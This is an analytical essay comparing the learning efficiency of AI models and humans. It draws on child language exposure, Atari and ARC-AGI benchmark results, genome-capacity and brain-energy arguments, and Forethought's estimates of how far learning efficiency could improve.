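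All of these timescales come from research by people, and they may be a poor guide to what happens next. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release, for which the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems. The model produced results on 372 of them and fully solved 63% of those, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation per result. That is extremely fast compared with the timescales above, but the model produced no results on more than 90% of the problems. Waiting times have fallen a lot for some questions, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

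### What general learning lacks

Coding theory, PAC learning and convex optimisation each had a problem that could be stated in a paragraph, with a clear criterion for solving it. In each field, researchers proved a bound before they proved that any method reached it, so they knew how much was left to gain. New ideas were also easy to check. Chung and colleagues could calculate how well a code would perform before building it, and Nesterov needed only a proof to check his method.

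General learning has no single agreed problem and no proven bound, and worst-case formulas like those of PAC learning are no substitute. A researcher can train a small network in an afternoon and measure its loss exactly, but methods that win at small scale don't always win at large scale, and a full-scale trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That makes it much easier for a good idea to be overlooked, as Gallager's codes were when they needed longer blocks than anyone could practically test.

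The missing bound takes away a target that seems to have helped elsewhere. Nemirovski and Yudin's bound showed that gradient descent might be taking hundreds of times more steps than it needed, which is a good reason to look for a better method. But researchers can also reach a limit, or get quite near it, without knowing it. Bagging reached an optimum without a proof to guide the work, and the simplex method was fast in practice for decades before anyone could explain why.

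Some narrower learning problems do meet all the conditions, such as predicting coin flips or the artificial sequences on which large transformers matched an exactly calculated optimum. If learning follows the precedents, research will reach the limit on problems like these first, and the most convincing progress on general learning would come from stating more parts of it precisely enough to prove a bound. It isn't clear that the parts people care about most, such as handling a task nobody foresaw, can be stated that precisely.

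## How far today's systems are from human learners

Nobody has proved a limit on how efficient general learning can be, so researchers usually compare machines with people. People may not learn optimally, but they show what is possible, so a machine that needs far more experience to learn the same thing has room to improve. The results vary enormously. Laboratories train models on tens or hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a child hears, yet the best models now need fewer moves than people to master an unfamiliar puzzle game.

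### The words a child hears

Recordings that Jill Gilkerson and colleagues made in American homes suggest that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That is 10 to 35 million by age five, and at most about 100 million by early adolescence. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the developmental psychologist Michael Frank compared such estimates with the training data of language models and found that the models received four or five orders of magnitude more words.

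Training sets have grown since then. Claude Opus 5 was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words. That is 75,000 times as many as a child hears by adolescence, and 200,000 to 750,000 times as many as by age five.

These ratios partly reflect how much more a model knows, since no five-year-old can draft a contract or write Python. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to match humans at a single skill. The BabyLM challenge, a contest that began in 2023, does roughly this by limiting entrants to 100 million words of text, or 10 million in a harder track.

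One of its tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In another test, EWoK, the model must use basic knowledge of the world, such as where an object will be after someone turns around. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, trained both on predicting the next word and on filling in missing ones:

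| Test (guessing scores 50%) | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 54.6% | 58.4% |

People agree with BLiMP's answers about 89% of the time, so on this test a model trained on about as many words as a child encounters comes close to an adult. But the model learned very little about the things the sentences describe, and it needed a lot of computation. Early BabyLM winners made hundreds of passes over the same text, and in 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher. They have since limited entrants to ten passes.

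Children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated how much visual data a child receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, the total is about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much data as 10 trillion tokens of text. At one byte per second per fibre, it is still about six times as much.

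However, most of what a child sees from one second to the next is nearly identical, so bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Blind children also learn to speak well, which suggests that sight isn't the main reason children need so few words. Adding sight doesn't easily close the gap for machines either. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network did learn from a child's own experience, but it learned far less language than a two-year-old knows.

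### Two hours of Atari

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. It practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days. The professional games tester who provided the human scores had practised each one for about two hours, so DQN used over 400 times as much experience.

Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues set a much harder standard in 2019 by allowing a program only 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. A score of 0% means playing no better than random button-pressing, and 100% means matching the human tester. Their program's median score was 14%. Two years later, EfficientZero, by Weirui Ye and colleagues, reached a median of about 110% and a mean of about 190%. It learned to predict the consequences of its actions and used those predictions to look ahead before each move, so it could practise partly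 in simulation. EfficientZero V2 raised the median to about 130% in 2024.

So programs that started from nothing matched a person's sample efficiency on these games, at least on average. But the 26 games leave out some of the hardest, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. In 2022 DeepMind's MEME beat the tester on all 57 games in the full collection, but it needed 390 million frames per game, or 75 days of play, which is about 900 times as long as the tester practised.

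Leading laboratories now mostly test general models trained on text about thousands of games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. This is weak evidence of how fast it learns, because its training text presumably included advice on how to play. A better test would use games that nobody has written about.

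### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. A person takes about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle.

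*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle benchmark, reviews earlier results. The winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 contest, 53.5%, came from networks that adjusted their parameters to each new puzzle before answering. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, reached 75.7% that December.

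The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, have multi-step rules and take people about five minutes each. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Outside the contest, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

These scores may overstate how well the models learn. A laboratory can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning, so that the hidden puzzles are hardly new to it. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. It gave Gemini 3 a puzzle as a table of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, and the model's reasoning still used ARC's colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

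ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player has a few keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must also work out the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games different, the designers used a version of minimum description length. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

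The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The people tested were about 500 members of the public, whom the Foundation didn't select for skill at puzzles.

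When the benchmark launched, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record of 30.2% in July. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

Part of that rise came from changes to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and decides what it can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's official harness in July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI tripled the model's scores by keeping the reasoning and summarising old material when the conversation grew too long.

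ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own tools for preserving the model's reasoning. The setup makes a large difference to the latest models:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
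| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got their highest scores with the Provider Adapter, and Fable presumably did too. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is listed at 99.1%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since the two models took the test under different conditions. But the adapter seems the fairer setup for a comparison with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago without having to write it all down.

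ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed comparison with people. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won.

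The action count excludes thinking, so a model can reason for any length of time between two actions, or write a program that searches thousands of possible moves, without affecting its score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that writes such programs. In one run, it finished 143 of 183 levels, and on those it used a median of 0.77 times as many actions as humans. That figure slightly overstates the agent's efficiency because it excludes the 40 levels the agent failed.

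Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so Astra cost roughly twenty times as much. This cost gap may not last. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.6% by running a freely available model on a single graphics card for nine hours, which probably cost less than a dollar per game.

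It is also unclear how new the games were to the models. Laboratories could have generated practice games in the same style, as the Foundation thinks they did with the earlier puzzles. And the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

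### Whether evolution counts as practice

Human players also start with prior knowledge. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much it helps by redrawing a simple video game so that, in some versions, ladders no longer looked like ladders and enemies no longer looked dangerous. The underlying game stayed the same, but removing these clues increased the time people needed from about two minutes to more than twenty. Prior knowledge therefore made players about ten times faster at this game.

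Some of that knowledge comes from childhood, and some of it is older. Babies seem to expect very early that objects will continue to exist and won't pass through one another. If evolution supplied these expectations, it played a role similar to a model's pre-training, and a comparison that counts pre-training should also count evolution across a line of ancestors going back 500 million years.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that the size of the genome limits how much a newborn can inherit from evolution. That inheritance comes mostly through the genome, which has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 2^37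 is a little over 100 billion. A full wiring diagram would need at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A trained model, by contrast, keeps every parameter from pre-training.

So evolution can't have stored detailed memories of our ancestors' experience, but it could still have given us a very good way of learning. A short rule can save a learner a lot of data. Suppose a network has to find a cat that could be in any of 10,000 positions in a picture. A single line of code can build in the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears. Without that line, the network might need examples of cats in many different positions.

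Zador argued that animals rely heavily on innate abilities, and that the small genome forces evolution to store general wiring rules, which may work better in new situations than a detailed plan. He and colleagues later trained a small artificial "genome" to generate the connections of a much larger network. That network could recognise handwritten digits quite well before any training of its own.

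The genome's capacity of six billion bits is also about ten times the information in the 100 million words a child hears. English text contains about one bit of information per letter, or roughly 6 bits per word, so those words hold about 600 million bits. Most of the genome probably has no function, but even a tenth of it could hold as much information as those words.

If we count the whole genome as text the child has already read, the gap between the child and a model trained on 7.5 trillion words (about 45 trillion bits) shrinks from 75,000-fold to about 7,000-fold. If we count only a tenth of the genome and use a five-year-old's exposure to language, the gap is about 70,000-fold. Evolution can therefore explain the gap only if a bit in the genome is worth thousands of bits of text. That is quite possible, as the example of the cats suggests, but then most of the human advantage lies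 in a compact set of learning rules. Those rules would be valuable to AI researchers, and there is no obvious reason why writing them down should take the 500 million years that evolution had.

If Sutskever is right about mathematics and programming, those rules must also be useful well beyond the problems that shaped them.

### Learning inside the context window

If evolution is a kind of pre-training, the natural comparison for a person learning something new is a trained model learning from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Models, including the small networks in the experiments on optimal prediction, learn far faster this way than from scratch.

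Gemini 1.5 learned from very little data to translate into Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google gave the model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. These came to some 250,000 tokens, and a child hears that many words in a few weeks. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. It may not have learned as a student would, because Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models got nearly all of the benefit from the translated examples rather than the grammatical explanations.

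ARC-AGI-3 provides similar evidence, because nobody retrains the model between levels. Frieder's agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and write what they learn into files, including which guesses were wrong. Frieder didn't train any parameters on the test games. Starting without pre-training is much harder, but Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* shows that a small network trained only on the puzzles can still solve some of them.

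The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models reason well only in areas that their training covered in depth, while people can reason about things they know little about. The paper dates from the spring, when the leading models scored below 1% on its games. Higher scores since then make the claim less convincing for games of this kind, but it could still be true of problems that look less like anything in the training data.

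### The gap under each way of counting

The size of the gap depends mainly on how much of each learner's past one includes:

| What is counted | Experience the machine needs, compared with a person |
|---|---|
| All the words in training, against all the words a child hears | 75,000 to 750,000 times as much |
| The same, with the genome added to the child's side as text | About 7,000 to 70,000 times as much |
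| Text needed to judge grammar nearly as well as an adult | About the same, but with many more passes over it |
| Atari games, starting from nothing | About the same on the median of 26 games, up to 900 times as much to win all 57 |
| New puzzle games, counting only actions in the game | About half as much |

The first two rows compare totals for learners that end up knowing very different things, so they probably exaggerate the difference in learning ability. The last row excludes the trillions of tokens Astra had read before its first game. It also excludes the words the players took in growing up, but there were perhaps a ten-thousandth as many of those.

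For the convergence thesis, the earlier rows matter more than the last, because research has to improve the whole process that produces a model. Someone buying a finished model can reasonably look only at the last row. Measured over the whole process, machines probably still need thousands of times as much language as people to become generally competent, though they can match people on narrower skills with similar amounts of data.

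## Whether human learning is already near the limit

If machines need thousands of times as much language as people do, better methods could probably cut that need at least a thousandfold. Whether they could go much further depends on how close people are to the limit. Estimates of how much more efficient than human learning it is possible to be range from almost no improvement to ten orders of magnitude.

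### Making the ball rounder

In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet objected to the idea that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so raising it is less like "making the tower taller" than "making the ball rounder". A ball that is nearly round can't be made much rounder. But a learner at 80% of the bound can improve by at most a quarter, while one at 1% can improve a hundredfold, so the comparison supports Chollet's objection only if people are already near the bound, as Towell takes him to believe.

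Chollet doesn't count speed, working memory or perfect recall as part of the ratio. He says machines' advantages in these areas are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". A person with a calculator can multiply faster, but still needs just as many examples to learn a new game.

The evidence Towell presents is that people beat AI systems at Chollet's ARC puzzles after seeing only a few examples of each. The latest models have since overtaken people on those puzzles, and even when people were ahead, their lead did not show that they were near the limit.

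Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but argues that they do so only on the sort of problem evolution prepared them for. Part of this argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which has little bearing on real problems. The stronger part is about working memory. People can consider only about seven things at once, and Towell argues that taking notes doesn't remove this limit, because they must still compare the notes a few at a time.

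Written notes help people test some patterns much more than they help people notice them. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an even number of its eight switches are up and off otherwise, and someone keeps setting the switches at random. The positions of any seven switches give no information about the lamp, since the eighth can always reverse the result. A person who compares seven switches at a time with the lamp will therefore never see a pattern, even with complete notes. But anyone who thinks of counting the switches that are up can check the idea with pencil and paper.

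Towell's real-world example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of its parts affect one another. Biologists worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold found patterns in the known shapes that no person had been able to use. Chollet could reply that people built AlphaFold, so it is one of their external tools. But if programs that learn count as tools, people with tools can never fall behind any machine, and we can no longer learn anything about brains from the claim that people are near the limit.

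### The energy that a brain needs

*Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) argues more broadly that the brain is efficient, and most of its argument is about hardware. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, from a contest about the post, summarises the claim as saying that the brain is on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, meaning that no machine could do better on one of these without doing worse on another.

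The argument about energy starts from the Landauer limit, the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit. At room temperature this is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV), a tiny amount. Cannell argues that real computing costs far more:

- A reliable bit needs up to 1 eV, because random heat would too often flip a weaker one.
- A synapse, the connection between two neurons, multiplies signals of continuously varying strength. To do this as precisely as an 8-bit number allows, it needs about 100,000 charged particles.
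- Every signal also loses energy along the wiring, which takes up most of the brain.

These add up to a minimum of between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A computer can store a bit with 1 eV and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so it has to lose only the 0.018 eV. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take less than 0.32 eV, whereas Cannell's method takes about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

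Cannell replied that the limit was meant only for conventional computers, which don't recover the energy, and agreed to say so more carefully. That settles most of the argument about physics in the critic's favour. The remaining engineering question is whether anyone can make practical computers that use superconducting wires or other ways of recovering energy.

The brain's energy use per operation doesn't tell us how efficiently it learns. Suppose mastering a profession takes 10^24 operations. A chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation would cut the electricity bill by 90%, but the learner would still need as many operations and examples. A better learning method would reduce the number of operations on any chip.

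The brain's energy budget explains why it is slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a computer chip's clock. Cannell calculates that a circuit equivalent to the brain would use about 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and about 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. Either would produce too much heat for a skull, but a data centre can spread 10 megawatts over a whole building. A trade-off between speed and power use that is optimal for an animal therefore needn't be optimal for a laboratory.

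Cannell concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts, a head-sized surface for cooling, and roughly 10 billion moments of experience. A laboratory can exceed all three. Cannell also leaves out the methods that people learn and invent, such as those for discovering new theories in physics, although much of people's skill at learning comes from these methods.

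### How well the brain uses its data

Cannell's theoretical argument starts from Solomonoff induction. A learner with room for a million models can test them all against each new bit of data, discard about half, and fill the space with new ones. The number of models it can try therefore grows in proportion to its total computation. If good models are spread evenly among bad ones, its error should follow a power law, falling by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in computation. Deep learning systems follow such laws. Cannell infers that the brain does too, and that both are already in the best possible class of learners.

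But that class is very wide. Two learners can follow power laws with the same exponent even if one always needs 1,000 times as much computation as the other to reach the same error. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a thousandfold or even a millionfold improvement.

The practical evidence compares the brain with AI systems from before 2022. Cannell finds the two roughly equal in vision, where the best networks matched a trained person at naming objects after seeing about 100 labelled pictures per category. In language, Cannell accepts that models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person, but thinks this is partly because people get better material. They choose what to read, and they can connect words with things they have seen and touched.

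Cannell estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years and that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level after the same number. The AlphaZero figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. Cannell counts 100,000 training updates of about 4,000 positions each as 4 million positions, but the total is 400 million. At Cannell's implied rate of 100 positions per game, AlphaZero learned from about 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional.

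Even if brains and machines learned equally efficiently, that alone wouldn't show that either was near the limit. Cannell argues that evolution and engineering are very different processes, so if both arrive at the same designs and scaling laws, the most likely reason is that both are approaching the same limit. This would be good evidence if the two processes were independent, but Cannell also describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain, so machines could easily share the brain's weaknesses.

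### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that people are nowhere near the limit is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. The first seven weeks of flickering form a grid of 4.2 million bits, and another grid follows every ten years. Scientists work out that the grids show objects in a five-dimensional space. The second grid shows them that the objects move, and the third shows how they accelerate. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists predicted. The grids turn out to be frames of a video, sent by rather slow-witted aliens who had no idea how much people could learn from it.

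In the story "That Alien Message", Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using data efficiently. The story's most disputed claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

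Counting bits doesn't rule out learning the laws of physics from a single video frame. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. If the laws of physics and a description of the scene took 10,000 bits to write down, a learner that started with Solomonoff's weights, which favor shorter descriptions, would need roughly 10,000 bits of relevant data to identify them, and a single frame can hold millions of bits.

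A computational physicist who writes as titotal objected in 2023 that very few of those bits are about gravity. Simple arithmetic supports this. At 30 frames per second, an apple that starts from rest has fallen 0.5 centimetres by the second frame and 2.2 by the third. From these positions a learner can calculate one number, an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. That fits Newton's theory, but it also fits a camera inside an accelerating rocket, or a world where the ground pulls everything down equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, so a learner that preferred simple theories might well rank it below the others.

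A second apple in the picture wouldn't help. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, apparently because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. For a fall of 2.2 centimetres, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than the width of an atom.

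titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity. Any learner that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

Whether the objections succeed depends on what "considering" a hypothesis means. titotal takes it to mean giving the theory a decent probability, and the objections are convincing on that reading. If it literally means giving the theory any weight, the claim is almost trivial, because a Solomonoff learner gives some weight to every computable theory before it has seen any frames.

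The story's broader point still holds. A learner can extract far more from the same data by thinking about it for longer, as the story's scientists did by spending ten years on each frame. But this is mostly an argument about computation, and Yudkowsky would bet that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data fully. Some facts also require the right experiment. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory with a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind, and no amount of thought about ordinary videos could have replaced this equipment.

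### Learners more general than people

Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that every intelligence is specialised, including ours. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* that some learners are still much more general than others. The reply ranks four ways of predicting coin flips from least to most general: always giving heads a 73% chance, Laplace's rule, a person (who can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails) and Solomonoff induction.

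A learner more general than a person might do almost as well as we do on the problems that suit us and far better on others, just as the two-tally coin predictor, Laplace's rule, does compared with a fixed prediction of 73% heads. Over 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule loses only about 5 bits more than the fixed prediction. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the fixed prediction loses about 1,400 bits more than Laplace's rule.

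Chollet's essay also asks whether a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. MIRI replies that our brains might be like a version of Laplace's rule for predicting coin flips that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. Its first estimate of the probability of heads is 73%. After 1,000 flips with only 70 heads, the estimate falls to 13%, so the rule adapts, but slowly. Even if the parts of the brain that control movement couldn't adapt to an octopus's body at all, that wouldn't show that a better design is impossible, because evolution never selected for that ability.

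This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be more general than a person, but its only example of a more general learner is one that nobody can build. MIRI's practical example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in three days, without studying human games, to play Go far better than any person. It needed nearly five million games against itself, which by Cannell's estimate is over a hundred times as many as a professional plays in ten years. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that machines can exceed human skill, but not that they can learn from less experience.

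### Adding up the room above the brain

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates how much more efficient training could become before reaching the limit, starting from when an AI can replace every researcher at an AI company. The estimate is of efficiency in computation, not in examples, and has two steps.

The first is the gap between that AI and a person. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. Forethought assumes that training the AI takes 10^28, and that the finished system is as useful per operation as a human expert. Its training is then four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. Forethought widens this to between two and six orders of magnitude to allow for errors in these figures.

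The remaining gap is between a person and the limit. Forethought lists seven possible improvements and multiplies them together:

| Possible improvement | Factor | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the brain enough data for its size | 10–100,000 | Extrapolation from language models |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3–10 | Rough count of study hours |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 | Guess |
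| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | Guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 | Rough calculation from IQ scores |
| A fundamentally better learning method | 3–30 | Guess |
| Better communication between learners | 3–10 | Guess |

The reasons for these guesses don't determine the numbers. A synapse can respond only to what happens near it, while gradient descent can adjust a whole network at once. Evolution also leaves bad designs in place, such as a nerve in the giraffe that runs down its neck and back up to end near where it started. Both points suggest that the brain could be better, but they don't explain why the last improvement to its learning method should be worth at most a factor of 30 and not 3,000. Forethought acknowledges that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork and that some of the factors could exceed its upper figures.

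The factor of 3 is a rough estimate based on an expert who studies for eight hours a day, which is a third of the time available. The share is smaller if much of that study is irrelevant. For human variation, Forethought makes a rough estimate by assuming that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is equivalent to adding about 30 IQ points, so adding 100 points would be equivalent to increasing computation about tenfold.

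The largest factor comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study that found a language model makes the best use of computation when trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and each second of life as one piece of data. By this count, the brain gets one piece of data per 100,000 synapses, about two million times less than the Chinchilla ratio.

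Chinchilla's formula shows what this would imply. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, the avoidable part of the loss is about

406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

With the brain's figures, the first term is 0.007 and the second is 1.24, so nearly all the loss comes from having too little data. The network that reaches the same total with the least computation would have about 250 million parameters and train on 8 billion tokens. Training it would take some 10^19 operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than the brain uses. Forethought reports a similar reduction of 4.5 orders of magnitude. But the formula clearly doesn't hold for brains, because it implies that a person learns no more than this network, which is a sixth the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic. The factor of 100,000 therefore has very little support. Forethought itself warns that brains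 may follow a quite different law.

Multiplying all the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Forethought lowered the top of the range to 10 because it considered 14 extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match a person gives a total of 6 to 16.

Changing the two least certain factors, which are also the widest, moves the total quite a lot:

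| Assumption | Orders of magnitude above people | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's estimate | 4–10 | 6–16 |
| The same without lowering the top of the range | 4–14 | 6–20 |
| The brain already has enough data for its size | 3–9 | 5–15 |
| In addition, better teaching material gains nothing | 2–6 | 4–12 |

The low end of the range is less cautious than it looks, because Forethought allowed for overlap between factors only at the high end. Six of the factors have low estimates of 3, which multiply to 729. If most of those six overlap or contribute nothing, the limit could be no more than ten times human learning efficiency.

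The total also depends on how efficient the AI is assumed to be at the start. A few months earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, had assumed a training run of 10^29 operations, which puts the AI five orders of magnitude behind a person. They added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for possible improvement beyond human efficiency, for a total of 9 to 17. One of the extra orders of magnitude comes only from assuming a less efficient AI, so it is not evidence about the limit.

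Forethought means these figures as gains in skill from the same amount of computation. They can't all be reductions in the computation needed to reach the same skill. Cutting 10^28 operations by sixteen orders of magnitude would leave 10^12, roughly what a large language model uses to produce a single word, and nobody expects to train a general intelligence with that few.

Some of the disagreement with Chollet comes from measuring different things. The proposed remedy for the brain's lack of data is to train a smaller network on eight times as much. That saves computation, but it would probably make the learner worse by Chollet's measure, which rates a learner lower the more experience it needs. People could therefore be close to the limit on data and still far from the limit on computation. Better teaching material and better communication don't improve the individual learner either. Chollet's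 ball represents the brain's own way of learning, and only three of the seven factors concern that: the brain's physical constraints, the variation between people, and a fundamentally better method. Together they give a factor of between 27 and 30,000, and two of the three are guesses.

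## What the record of algorithmic progress says about a ceiling

Direct estimates of the limit depend heavily on guesses, so another approach is to check whether progress has started to slow, as it might near a ceiling. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the data or computation needed to reach the same result. Researchers have measured it in image recognition, games and language, and have found rapid improvement with no clear slowdown. This is weaker evidence for a distant ceiling than it seems, because much of the measured progress comes from better data and bigger budgets, and even real algorithmic progress can stay fast until shortly before a limit.

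### Fixing the level and counting the cost

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and recording how much data or computation each new system needs to reach it. OpenAI's 2020 analysis, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, used the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the main image recognition contest in 2012. GoogLeNet matched it in 2014 with 4.3 times less computation. MobileNet needed 11 times less in April 2017, ShuffleNet 21 times less in July 2017, and EfficientNet 44 times less in May 2019. On average, the computation required halved about every 16 months.

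This method measures progress only after somebody has reached the chosen level. It leaves out the work that first made that level possible, even with a lot of compute, although Hernandez and Brown thought this step usually involved more conceptual progress than the later reductions in compute. They also declined to predict how long the trend would last.

In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) applied the same idea to the amount of experience a program needs. Dorner used published training curves for 57 Atari games to count the frames that each new program needed to match an older program's median score. That number halved every 10 to 18 months, depending on which older program was used for comparison. On simulated robot tasks with camera-like input, it halved every 4 to 9 months.

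Sample efficiency on Atari games improved unevenly. It hardly rose in 2016, then rose quickly after researchers began training programs to predict the whole range of possible scores instead of the average. Some of the 2019 gains came from changing the settings of Rainbow, a 2017 program. Apparently nobody had tried very hard to make it learn from few frames. Researchers had mostly pursued high scores, and over five years the largest projects went from using 38 days of play per game to more than 47 years.

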